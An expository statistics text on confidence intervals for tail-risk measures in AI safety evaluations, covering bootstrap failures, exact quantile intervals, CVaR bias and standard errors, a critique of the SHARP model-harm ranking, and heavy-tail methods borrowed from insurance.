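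1. Draw 60 of the 300 scores at random, with replacement, and record the highest. Repeat this thousands of times.
2. Find the score that about 95% of these maxima reach. Here it is 55, which is 42 points below the observed maximum of 97.
3. Multiply the distance by 60/300, which gives 8.4.
4. Add this to the observed maximum to get a 95% upper bound of 105.4.

With m = 150, the bound is 109.5. Both bounds exceed 100, the scale's maximum, so the testers learn nothing from them.

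The table shows how often the bounds in Bickel and colleagues' simulations contained the true value. The intended coverage was 90%.

| Observations | Ordinary bootstrap | Moderate m | m = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 78% (m = 30) | 82% |
| 100 | 75% | 82% (m = 40) | 87% |
| 400 | 75% | 86% (m = 80) | – |

Resampling fewer observations helped in every case, but no version reached 90% coverage. The team tried extrapolating from two values of m, which usually made coverage worse. They concluded that the method needed a way to choose m from the data.

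*On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap* (Bickel and Sakov, 2008) studied a rule for choosing m. The tester tries a sequence of sizes, each about three-quarters of the one before. For 313 prompts, the sizes are 313, 235, 177, 133, 100 and so on. The tester computes the distribution of the rescaled distances for each size, then picks m where the distributions for two consecutive sizes are most alike, because the exact value of m should hardly matter once it is in the right range.

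In their paper on *moonboot*, a software package for these methods, Dalitz and Lögler (2025) compared this rule with two others in 10,000 simulated samples per setting. With Bickel and Sakov's rule, coverage approached the intended 95% as the samples grew, but the chosen m varied greatly between samples. With another published rule, which chooses the m that makes the interval's ends most stable, coverage never came close to 95%.

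The correction factor m/n is another weak point, because it is right for a maximum only if the scores do not thin out towards the top. Testers who aren't sure can estimate the factor from the data, in the form (m/n)^β. In Dalitz and Lögler's simulations with 100 observations, the true β for a maximum was 1, but the variance-based estimates averaged 0.68 or 0.96, depending on a setting for which they found no universally good value. With m = 60 and n = 300, a β of 0.68 would increase the 8.4 points in the example to 14.1. For a mean, where the ordinary bootstrap works, the m-out-of-n version was competitive only with at least about 2,000 observations and a lucky choice of m. It seems best kept for statistics on which the ordinary bootstrap fails.

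The failure of the bootstrap does not mean that no valid interval exists. Loh (1984), in *Estimating an Endpoint of a Distribution with Resampling Methods*, showed that asymptotically valid intervals are possible in some situations, contrary to what Bickel and Freedman's example had suggested. The argument about gaps leads to a simple one. If the testers multiply the distance between the highest and third-highest scores by c before adding it to the maximum, the bound fails with probability

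1 / (1 + c)²

The bootstrap in effect sets c to 1, which gives a failure probability of 1/4. Setting c to 3.47 reduces that probability to 5%. For the fictional evaluation, the bound is then 97 + 3.47 × 13 = 142, even further beyond the end of the scale.

A confidence bound for the maximum is rarely worth computing on a bounded scale. StrongREJECT's judges cannot give more than 1, and testers can assume that some prompt would get a 1. Knowing how common high-scoring prompts are is more useful. If the highest score in a test of 313 prompts is 0.5, testers can use the formula for a test with no failures to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.96% of prompts in the population would score 0.75 or more.

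### Exact intervals for a quantile

A confidence interval for a quantile can be computed without resampling or assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Its endpoints are order statistics, which are scores at a given rank, such as the tenth highest.

Each of the 313 scores has a 5% chance of being above the population's 0.95 quantile, so the number of scores above it, K, follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 15.65. The tenth-highest score is below the quantile only if K is 9 or less, which has a probability of 4.7%. That makes it a 95% upper confidence bound on the quantile. The eleventh-highest score would be below the quantile 8.5% of the time.

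For the p quantile and the j-th highest of n scores, the general rule is

P(j-th highest score is below the quantile) = P(K ≤ j − 1)

where K is binomial with n trials and success probability 1 − p. The testers choose the largest j for which this probability is at most 5%.

The estimate of the 0.95 quantile from 313 scores is the sixteenth-highest score. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The upper end is the ninth-highest score, which is below the true quantile in 2.4% of samples, and the lower end is the 25th-highest, which is above it in 1.5%. The interval's true coverage is therefore 96.1%, slightly more than 95% because ranks are whole numbers.

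For the 0.99 quantile, even the highest score may be too low. It is below the quantile only if every prompt in the sample comes from the milder 99% of the population:

P(K = 0) = 0.99^n

The probability that a test includes no prompt from the worst 1% is calculated in the same way as the probability that a benchmark shows no failures. It first falls below 5% at 299 prompts, so from that size on, the highest score is a valid 95% upper bound on the 99th percentile. An equal-tailed two-sided 95% interval needs a probability of at most 2.5%, which requires at least 368 prompts.

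StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, is between these two sizes. Its highest score is too low 4.3% of the time, which is acceptable for a one-sided bound but not for the upper end of an equal-tailed interval. A tester can still report a lopsided interval from the ninth-highest score to the highest, which has 95.2% coverage. The tester should disclose that nearly all of this interval's errors are on the dangerous side, where the whole interval falls below the true value.

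The fictional evaluation has 300 prompts, just enough for the one-sided bound. Its 0.95 quantile was 55, with a 95% upper bound of 64, the ninth-highest score. Its 0.99 quantile was 84, with an upper bound of 97, the maximum. The maximum is more useful as a bound on the 0.99 quantile than as an estimate of the worst possible score. It cannot serve as a bound on much higher quantiles. The 0.999 quantile is above all 313 scores in 73% of samples, and estimating it requires a model of the tail.

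### The asymptotic formula and the bootstrap for quantiles

The asymptotic interval for a quantile is also centred on the estimate, but its standard error contains an extra quantity:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / f

Here f is the density of the scores at the quantile, or the share of prompts per point of score. Moving a few places in the sorted list hardly changes the score where scores are densely packed, but changes it a lot where they are sparse, as they usually are in a tail.

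The testers have to estimate f from the few scores near the quantile, and the formula doesn't specify how wide a range of scores to use. In the fictional evaluation, six of the 300 scores are in the nine points above 55, so f is about 0.0022. The standard error is then 5.7 and the one-sided upper bound is 64.3, close to the exact bound of 64. If the testers use only the one point between 54 and 55, which contains one score, f is 0.0033 and the upper bound is 61.2.

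The effect of an error in the density f can be calculated for an exponential tail, in which each extra point of score reduces the remaining share of prompts by the same factor. With 313 prompts and the correct density, the 95% upper bound on the 0.95 quantile has 96% coverage. If the testers overestimate the density by 50%, coverage falls to 88%. The formula is adequate in this case, and most of the risk comes from error in the density estimate.

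The bootstrap avoids estimating a density. Bickel and Freedman proved it valid for quantiles, and de Haan and Zhou (2021), in *Bootstrapping Extreme Value Estimators*, extended such results far into the tail. Their proof requires the number of observations above the quantile to grow without limit as the sample grows. With 313 prompts, about 16 scores are above the 0.95 quantile but only about three above the 0.99.

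The effect of these small numbers can be calculated exactly, because the ends of a percentile interval for a quantile are order statistics. The 0.95 quantile of a resample is its sixteenth-highest score, which exceeds the original tenth-highest only if at least 16 of the 313 draws land on the top nine scores. This happens about 2% of the time, so the tenth-highest score is the 97.5% point of the bootstrap distribution and the upper end of the interval. The exact method uses the ninth-highest.

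| 313 scores without ties | 0.95 quantile | 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 16th highest | 4th highest |
| Exact equal-tailed 95% interval | 25th to 9th highest | Needs 368 prompts |
| Bootstrap 95% interval | 25th to 10th highest | 9th to 2nd highest |
| Coverage of the bootstrap interval | 93.8% | 81.6% |
| Samples in which the bootstrap interval is too low | 4.7% | 17.9% |

These coverages hold for any continuous distribution of scores. Software that interpolates between neighbouring scores gives slightly different ends.

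For the 0.95 quantile, the bootstrap interval's coverage is only a little below 95%, though its upper end is too low about twice as often as it should be. For the 0.99 quantile, the upper end is the second-highest score, which is too low whenever the sample contains no more than one prompt from the worst 1%. This happens in more than one sample in six. The exact method is safer, and it is also simpler because the testers only have to sort the scores and look up a rank. The m-out-of-n bootstrap doesn't seem to offer an advantage here. Dalitz and Lögler cite a result that the best m for a quantile grows in proportion to n^(2/3). If the constant is about 1, m is about 46 for 313 prompts, and a resample of that size contains only two or three prompts from the worst 5%.

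### Tied scores

With a five-level judge, many responses have the same score and the 0.95 quantile can take only five values. A small change in the results can therefore move the quantile by a whole level or not at all.

Suppose the judge gives these scores to 313 responses:

| Score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 290 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Fifteen responses score 0.5 or more, so the 0.95 quantile, which is the sixteenth-highest score, is 0.25. If one more response had scored 0.5 instead of 0.25, the quantile would have doubled to 0.5. The exact interval runs from the 25th-highest score, 0, to the ninth-highest, 0.5, and so covers three of the five possible values.

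The exact interval remains valid when scores are tied, and ties can only increase its coverage. With ties, at least 5% of prompts score at or above the true 0.95 quantile and at most 5% score strictly above it, and both facts make the interval less likely to miss the quantile. The same reasoning applies to the bootstrap percentile interval, so the coverages in the earlier table become minimums. An interval has zero width when both ends fall on the same level, but it can still be correct because the true quantile is also one of the five levels.

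The estimate itself becomes unreliable if the share of prompts at or above some score is exactly 5%. Jentsch and Leucht (2015), in *Bootstrapping sample quantiles of discrete data*, analyse the simplest case, the median of fair coin flips scored 0 or 1. By the usual definition the true median is 0, but the sample median is 1 about half the time, however many flips there are. Similarly, if exactly 5% of prompts score 0.75 or more, the 0.95 quantile of a 313-prompt sample will be at least 0.75 in about half of samples and at most 0.5 in the rest.

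The bootstrap does not reproduce this even split. In one large sample of coin flips, 90% of resamples may have a median of 0, while in another only 20% do. Jentsch and Leucht prove that this percentage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The m-out-of-n bootstrap corrects the problem if the tester uses the resampled quantiles directly, but not if the tester first subtracts the sample quantile from them. The resulting intervals tend to be wider than necessary.

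Jentsch and Leucht also consider mid-quantiles, which change smoothly. Their calculation assigns each score level the share of responses below it plus half the share at it, then interpolates linearly between levels. In the example, the mid-quantile at 0.95 is 0.36, and one extra response at 0.5 raises it only to 0.38. The mid-quantile is more stable, but a harm score of 0.36 does not match any level in the judge's rubric.

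In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five open models. They scored one answer per request from each model with the five-level judge and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The answers were "greedy", meaning that the model always picked its most probable next word. Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers to 16.6% of requests. The other four models gave harmful answers to 5, 5, 3 and 1 of the 313 requests (1.6%, 1.6%, 1.0% and 0.3%).

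For Llama-3.2-1B, the entire exact interval for the 0.95 quantile is in the harmful range. For the other four models, the ninth-highest score is at most 0.5, so the interval excludes harmful values. The 0.99 quantile is the fourth-highest score. It is harmful for the two models with five harmful answers but not for Phi-4, which has three. One more harmful answer would have put Phi-4's 0.99 quantile in the harmful range. The 95% upper bound on the 0.99 quantile is the highest score, which is harmful for all five models, including the one with a single harmful answer.

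On such a coarse scale, a statement about a quantile is equivalent to a statement about a failure rate. A 0.95 quantile of at least 0.75 means that at least 5% of prompts get a harmful answer. A model with 5 harmful answers in 313 has a failure rate of 1.6%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 0.5% to 3.7%. This is more informative than "the 0.95 quantile is at most 0.5", and it does not jump when one answer changes. Testers with a five-level judge would do better to report the share of responses at or above each level, with an interval for each share.

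### An estimate outside its own interval

Bootstrap intervals can also go wrong when testers maximise over something other than prompts. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a tool for checking whether someone has removed a model's safety training. The tool feeds the model 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, such as requests for instructions to build an explosive device and to build a birdhouse. It records the model's activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute for each prompt. It then finds the layer and direction in which the harmful and harmless prompts are furthest apart, and reports that separation in standard deviations. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5.

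For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the separation was 8.37, which is above the 95% bootstrap interval of 3.64 to 7.95 (1,000 resamples). Higher values on this test suggest a safer model, so an overestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

Messenger attributes the discrepancy to the search. A direction chosen to best separate 16 particular pairs fits their accidental features, so the reported separation is too high and most resamples give a lower one. This cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because the estimates for two models without safety training were below their intervals (0.69 against 0.76 to 2.70, and 0.48 against 0.52 to 1.63). Repetition may have contributed, since a resample of 16 pairs contains only about ten different pairs on average, and fewer distinct prompts can be easier to separate.

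Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead of the estimate. Four of the six instruction-tuned models that had passed would then fall below 3.5. This is more cautious, but it doesn't guarantee the nominal coverage, because an interval that excludes its own estimate suggests that the resamples behave differently from the original sample. It would be sounder to choose the layer and direction using some of the pairs and measure the separation on the others. Messenger suggests a version of this for future releases, though 16 pairs leave few for either step.

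## SHARP: average harm over the worst 5% of 901 prompts

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) ranks eleven language models by the social harm in their responses, using CVaR at 0.95, the average over the worst 5% of prompts. Every model received the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, some of them from BBQ, a public set of questions that test for stereotypes. Five per cent of 901 is 45.05, and the paper's definition includes every score at or above the quantile, so 46 responses determine each model's CVaR.

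### How judge ratings become a log-risk score

Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) judge each response without information about which model wrote it. Each judge's ratings produce four scores from 0 to 1, for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. On each of these dimensions, a formula combines the three judges' scores X₁, X₂ and X₃:

h = 0.2 × ln[(e^(X₁/0.2) + e^(X₂/0.2) + e^(X₃/0.2)) / 3]

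The result lies between the average and the highest of the three scores, so one severe judgement counts for more than it would in an average. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.40 but give a result of 0.60.

The response's total score, which the team calls cumulative log-risk, adds up the four dimensions after a logarithmic transformation:

L = sum of −ln(1 − h + 0.000001) over the four dimensions

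A dimension with h = 0 adds nothing, one with h = 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with h = 0.9 adds 2.3. At h = 1, the small constant keeps the logarithm finite, and the dimension adds −ln(0.000001) = 13.8.

Raising one dimension from 0 to 1 on a single prompt in the tail adds 13.8 / 46 = 0.30 to a model's CVaR. Four of the eleven models have CVaRs between 3.50 and 3.90, so one more maximum score could change their order.

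The combined score h reaches 1 only if all three judges score the dimension at 1. If one of them gives 0.9 instead, h falls to 0.97 and the dimension adds 3.6 to the prompt's score rather than 13.8. So a difference of 0.1 in one judge's score on one prompt can move the CVaR by 0.22. Such differences have little effect in the middle of the scale, where raising h from 0.50 to 0.55 adds only 0.11 to the prompt's score.

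The judges can reach the maximum score most easily for bias. The formula multiplies a base score by up to 1.5 when the bias is explicit and affects people who belong to several groups, then caps the result at 1, so a base score of 0.67 can be enough. This may partly explain why bias contributes the most to the CVaR of the two Llama models, at 44% and 39%.

The figure of 13.8 also depends on the added constant of 0.000001, which is unrelated to harm. If the constant were 0.001, a maximum score would add 6.9 instead. Abhishek and colleagues tested whether their rankings depend on the judges, the 0.2 in the first formula and the tail level, but report no such test for this constant.

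### The CVaR estimator and its standard error

The fictional evaluation from the first section has 300 prompts. Its fifteen highest scores average 70, and its 0.95 quantile is 55. Another set of 300 prompts would have a different quantile, so the tail would begin at a different score, and the standard error of the average has to include this variation. Treating the fifteen scores as an ordinary sample and dividing their standard deviation of 13.0 by √15 gives 3.3, which is too small because it leaves this variation out.

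To include both sources of error, write L for the score, a for the level (0.95) and q for the quantile. The expression (L − q)+ means the number of points by which a score exceeds q, or zero if it doesn't. CVaR is the quantile plus the average excess among the worst 5%:

CVaR = q + E[(L − q)+] / (1 − a)

The fifteen scores exceed 55 by a total of 225 points, an average of 0.75 over all 300 prompts. Dividing 0.75 by 0.05 gives 15, so the estimate is 55 + 15 = 70, as before.

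In this form, the estimate is a constant plus a mean over all 300 prompts, most of which contribute zero. The ordinary formula for the variance of a mean then gives

variance = Var((L − q)+) / (n(1 − a)²)

The derivation treats the cut-off q as known, although the testers estimate it. In a large sample this makes little difference, because a small error in q changes the two parts of the estimate by nearly equal and opposite amounts. If q is one point too high, the first part rises by one point. About 5% of prompts each lose one point of excess, so the second part falls by about 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 point.

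For the fictional evaluation, the variance of the 300 excesses is 18.5, so

standard error = √(18.5 / 300) / 0.05 = 5.0

95% interval = 70 ± 1.96 × 5.0 = 60.3 to 79.7

The standard error of the mean of all 300 scores was only 1.04. An interval based on the naive standard error of 3.3 would contain the true value about 80% of the time, even if the normal approximation were perfect.

Manistre and Hancock (2008), in *Summary of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"*, write the same variance in a form that separates the two sources of error:

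variance = [Var(L given L > q) + a(CVaR − q)²] / (n(1 − a))

The first term is the spread of scores within the tail, and the second comes from uncertainty about where the tail begins. In the example they are 157 and 214, so the naive method leaves out more than half of the variance. The formula requires this variance to be finite, which it always is on a scale from 0 to 100 but can fail to be for unbounded scores with heavy tails.

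### Why the estimate is too low on average

CVaR is also the solution to a minimisation problem. For any cut-off c, compute

G(c) = c + E[(L − c)+] / (1 − a)

G is lowest at c = q, where it equals the CVaR. In the fictional sample, G is 70.0 at a cut-off of 55, 70.8 at 60 and at least 70.3 at 50. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) includes a proof that minimising G and averaging the tail give estimates with the same normal distribution in large samples.

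If the testers knew the true quantile, they could put it into the formula and their estimate would be right on average, because the sample mean of the excesses is an unbiased estimate of the population mean. Since they don't know it, they use the cut-off that gives the lowest value in their own sample. That value can't be higher than the value at the true quantile and is nearly always a little lower, so on average the estimate is too low and the model looks safer than it is.

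The same thing happens whenever somebody minimises a sample average. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved that the expected sample minimum never exceeds the true minimum and never falls as the sample grows.

The size of the bias follows from the shape of G near its minimum, which is approximately a parabola with curvature f / (1 − a), where f is the density of scores at the quantile. If the estimated quantile is off by d, the minimum is lower than the value at the true quantile by about half the curvature times d². The average of d² is the variance of a sample quantile, a(1 − a) / (nf²). Multiplying the two gives

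bias ≈ −a / (2nf)

Gribkova, Su and Wang (2026) proved this formula in *Asymptotic Expansion and Bounds for the Bias of Empirical Tail Value-at-Risk*. They note that the bias is usually worse at higher levels and for heavier tails, because scores are sparser there and f is smaller. In their simulations, the formula was accurate even for a few hundred observations when the distribution was known, but much less reliable at 100 or 300 observations when they had to estimate f from the data.

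In the fictional evaluation, f is between 0.0022 and 0.0033, depending on how many scores near the quantile the testers use to estimate it. The bias is therefore between −0.7 and −0.5 points, much smaller than the standard error of 5.0. Kim and Hardy (2007), in *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, found a similar ratio of bias to standard error when they drew 20,000 samples from each of three models of insurance losses. With 200 observations, the estimate of CVaR at 0.95 was too low by 1.3% to 2.7% on average, and the estimate's standard deviation was 13% to 18% of the true value. With 1,000 observations, the bias was at most 0.5% and the standard deviation 6% to 8%. At the 0.99 level with 200 observations, only two of which are in the tail, the estimate was 4% to 6% too low.

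SHARP's definition adds a little more bias. It averages the top 46 scores instead of the top 45 and a twentieth of the next, which gives too much weight to the mildest score in the tail. Gribkova and colleagues show that the resulting estimate is never higher than the exact CVaR. With 901 prompts, the difference is about 2% of the gap between the CVaR and the quantile.

Ko, Russo and Shyamalkumar (2009) proved in *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* that no unbiased estimator of CVaR exists without some assumption about the shape of the distribution. The bootstrap can still estimate the bias, because resamples understate the sample's CVaR much as the sample understates the population's. Kim and Hardy used this to correct their estimates at the 0.95 level and reduced the bias to less than 0.1%. The correction also made the estimates slightly more variable, so their overall accuracy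 hardly changed. Kim and Hardy cite a rule of thumb that a correction is worthwhile if the bias is more than a quarter of the standard error. In the fictional evaluation, the bias is at most about a seventh of the standard error.

An uncorrected percentile interval makes the bias worse. In Kim and Hardy's lognormal example with 200 observations, the estimates averaged 2.7% below the true value, and the estimates from their resamples averaged 5.4% below it. The interval's ends are percentiles of those resampled estimates, so both ends are too low by about twice the bias.

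### Eleven models and their intervals

Abhishek and colleagues computed percentile intervals from 10,000 resamples of the 901 prompts.

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR at 0.95 | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 |
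| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65 to 9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives an approximate standard error, which is between 3% and 10% of the CVaR. If the bias is similar to the bias Kim and Hardy report at 1,000 observations, it is about half a per cent and doesn't affect the ranking. Five of the eleven intervals extend further below the estimate than above it, which is surprising for scores with a long upper tail. A likely cause is that the percentile method shifts intervals downward.

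A comparison of two models should use the standard error of the difference between their estimates, because the models can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap. Suppose two independent estimates have the same standard error, s. Their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.92s apart, but the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a difference of 2.77s is already significant at the 5% level.

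The paired bootstrap directly tests the difference in CVaR between two models. In each of the 10,000 resamples, the team computed both models' CVaR on the same prompts and subtracted one from the other. They counted the models as separable if the 95% percentile interval for this difference excluded zero.

Of the 55 possible pairs, 44 are separable. Fourteen pairs have overlapping intervals, so at least three of those are separable despite the overlap. Judging by the interval widths, the three are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B.

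Pairing makes these comparisons only slightly more precise. For the two Llama models, the interval for the difference is about 10% narrower than it would be for two independent sets of prompts. For DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large it is 11% narrower, and for the other four pairs that Abhishek and colleagues list as most ambiguous, it is at most 4% narrower. Pairing usually helps more because a hard prompt raises both models' scores and its effect cancels out in the difference. But CVaR depends only on the worst failures, and these can occur on different prompts even when the two models' scores tend to rise on the same ones.

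### How far the comparisons support the paper's claims

The argument for ranking models by CVaR is that an average can hide rare but severe failures. Abhishek and colleagues give the example of a "decision flip" between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, which have similar means but, they write, a different order under CVaR. However, their table ranks the two models seventh and eighth under both metrics. The CVaRs differ by 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 1.25, so the difference could be due to chance.

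Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher CVaR. This is the only one of the 55 pairs that changes order, and the intervals for both metrics overlap heavily, so the reversal isn't good evidence of a difference either.

The abstract also states that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. No pair in the table fits that description. Wherever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. From the safest model to the riskiest, the mean rises nearly fourteenfold and the CVaR fivefold. For these models and prompts, CVaR adds almost nothing to the ranking given by the mean. In some other comparison, CVaR could still reveal a dangerous model with a good average. It also measures how severe the worst cases are, which the mean does not.

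The count of 44 separable pairs should be discounted further for the number of comparisons. Each of the 55 comparisons has about a 5% chance of showing a false difference if the two models are equally risky. SHARP uses Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests, for a separate set of tests on typical prompts, but doesn't report one for the CVaR comparisons. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the estimates as normal and independent, reproduces the count of 44. Adding Holm's correction leaves about 36. Most of the lost pairs involve GPT-4o or one of the Llama models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 remains separable from all ten other models.

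Abhishek and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depends on the tail level. Moving from 0.95 to 0.90 or to 0.975 swaps only one pair of neighbours in the ranking. This is evidence that the choice of 0.95 did not produce the result, but it is weak evidence about sampling error because all three rankings come from the same responses. The worst 2.5% of prompts are also in the worst 5%, and one extreme response raises the CVaR at every level. A new set of 901 prompts could change the order more.

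SHARP recommends sorting the models into risk tiers instead of relying on exact ranks. That is sensible because many neighbouring models are statistically inseparable. But SHARP defines the tiers by whether intervals overlap, a test it rejects in its own appendix. Overlap also does not divide the models into clear groups. Qwen3-235B's interval overlaps with those of both Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which do not overlap with each other.

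SHARP adds that users may treat models in the same tier as interchangeable if they have no other reason to choose between them. Failing to find a difference is weak support for this. The interval for the difference between the two Llama models runs from −1.36 to 2.44, and its upper end is larger than the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the next-best model.

### Errors that the intervals leave out

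The intervals do not account for judge error, which could be large because the log-risk formula magnifies small disagreements near the top of the scale. Over all prompts, the average rank correlation between two judges ranges from 0.46 to 0.70, depending on the pair and the dimension. A correlation of 1 would mean that both judges put the prompts in the same order.

The ranking of models changed little when any one judge was left out. Leaving out GPT-5.1 didn't change the order, and leaving out either of the other two judges reversed 3 of the 55 model pairs. But this test can't detect an error that all three judges share, and the study has no human ratings to compare with the judges' scores. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also among the models evaluated. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

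SHARP also states that a log-risk score is not a probability of harm, and it makes no claim about how often the models cause harm in the real world. A model can get a low score by refusing to answer, which may not be what its users need. The prompts are mostly in English and reflect Western concerns. The results therefore describe how the models compare on this set of prompts with these judges. The intervals also assume that the prompts are independent, so they are probably too narrow if many prompts share a template.

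### Release rules with a CVaR threshold

Abhishek and colleagues propose that users set a tolerance for CVaR and exclude every model above it. With a tolerance of 4.0, five of the eleven models would pass, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro have intervals entirely below 4.0. The true CVaR of the other three could easily be over the limit.

The effect of such a rule is easier to calculate for the fictional evaluation, where the estimated CVaR has a standard error of 5.0 and a bias of −0.7. Suppose a developer releases any model whose estimated CVaR is at most 75. The table shows the chance that a model passes, using the normal approximation. In the last column, the developer applies the limit to the 95% upper bound (the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors) instead of the estimate.

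| True CVaR | Estimate at most 75, no bias | Estimate at most 75, with bias | Upper bound at most 75, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 84% | 87% | 31% |
| 75 | 50% | 56% | 7% |
| 78 | 27% | 32% | 2% |
| 85 | 2% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

A model with a true CVaR of 78 breaks the rule but passes 32% of the time. Bias accounts for five of those percentage points and sampling error for the rest, so correcting the bias alone would prevent only a small share of these wrong passes. Using the upper bound prevents most of them, but it also rejects a model with a true CVaR of 70 in more than two-thirds of tests.

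Banks have a similar problem when they use estimated risk to decide how much capital to hold. Pitera and Schmidt (2020), in *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails*, report that the usual estimates often understate risk, and that this worsens the results of backtests, which compare the estimates with later losses. The effect is strongest in small samples.

The last column is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the standard error is always 5.0, but the standard error is smaller in samples with too few bad prompts. The fictional evaluation has an estimate of 70 and an upper bound of 78.2, so the developer would hold the model back. Replacing only the prompt that scored 97 with an ordinary one would lower the estimate to 67.1, the standard error to 4.3 and the upper bound to 74.3, and the developer would release the model. Guaranteed bounds on CVaR avoid the normal approximation,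 but they are wider.

Repeated testing weakens a CVaR threshold just as it weakens a test with no failures. If a developer tests five versions of a model, all with a true CVaR of 78, on 300 new prompts each, there is an 86% chance that at least one passes the rule that uses the estimate. The developer can largely prevent this by testing the chosen version again on new prompts and ignoring its first result.

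More prompts reduce both kinds of wrong decision. With 1,200 prompts instead of 300, the standard error halves to 2.5 and the bias shrinks by three quarters, to about −0.2. Under the upper-bound rule, a model with a true CVaR of 70 passes 66% of the time instead of 31%, and a model exactly at the limit passes 6% of the time.

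## Insurance and financial losses: interval coverage under heavy tails

The standard errors given so far for CVaR assume that scores have a finite variance. Insurers and banks cannot assume this, because one fire or market crash can cost more than years of ordinary losses. They have studied tail estimates for decades, and much of what they learned applies to any small sample with a few very large values.

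The tail index, written ξ (xi), measures how slowly extreme values become rarer as they get larger. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the share of losses above a high value x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−1/ξ). Doubling x then cuts that share to a sixteenth if ξ is 0.25, to a quarter if ξ is 0.5, and to a half if ξ is 1. Exponential and normal distributions have thinner tails and an index of 0. One method for forecasting a model's worst prompt in deployment also assumes an index of 0. A negative index means the values have an upper limit.

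The variance is infinite when ξ is at least 1/2. At ξ = 1/2, losses twice as large are a quarter as common, but their squares are four times as large. Losses between 200 and 400 therefore add as much to the average squared loss as losses between 100 and 200, and each further doubling adds the same amount again, so the total has no limit. By the same argument, the mean is infinite when ξ is at least 1. So is CVaR, because it is a mean over the worst cases, but quantiles exist for any ξ.

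Both thresholds matter in practice. Pitera and Schmidt use an index of 0.39 for the S&P 500 and 1.19 for operational losses in banking. They leave the operational losses out of their CVaR tests because the CVaR is infinite.

### Means and CVaR with infinite variance

The normal approximation for CVaR requires a finite variance (Necir, Rassoul and Zitikis, 2010, *The Actuarial CTE Risk Measure for Heavytailed Losses*). Testers get no warning when this requirement fails, because the standard deviation and CVaR of any finite sample are finite.

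When losses have infinite variance, the few largest determine most of the error in the sample mean however large the sample is, whereas with finite variance each loss has a negligible effect on the mean of a large enough sample. The error also shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−(1−ξ)) instead of 1/√n. At ξ = 0.75, halving the error takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times.

Athreya proved in 1987 that the ordinary bootstrap for a mean fails in this case. The largest loss is absent from about 37% of resamples, appears once in another 37%, and appears at least twice in the rest. If that loss makes up much of the total, the resampled means form separate clusters whose positions depend on its size. Another sample would give different clusters, even as n grows. The bootstrap fails for a raw maximum for much the same reason.

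### Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution

Actuaries often avoid this problem by fitting a curve to the tail. They choose a high threshold u and look only at the losses above it. For most common distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

share of losses above x = s × [1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ)

Here s is the share of losses above the threshold and β is a scale, in the same units as the losses. Solving for x gives the quantile at level a, and averaging beyond it gives CVaR:

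quantile = u + (β/ξ) × [(s/(1 − a))^ξ − 1]

CVaR = (quantile + β − ξu) / (1 − ξ)

Suppose testers let an AI agent make 300 purchases and record how much money it wastes on each. Thirty losses are above $100, so u is 100 and s is 0.1. The best fit to those thirty has ξ = 0.4 and β = 80. The 0.99 quantile is then

100 + (80/0.4) × [(0.1/0.01)^0.4 − 1] = $402

and the CVaR at 0.99 is (402 + 80 − 40)/0.6 = $737. The same formulas give a 0.999 quantile of $1,162 and a CVaR of about $2,000 at that level, although 300 purchases will usually include no loss that rare.

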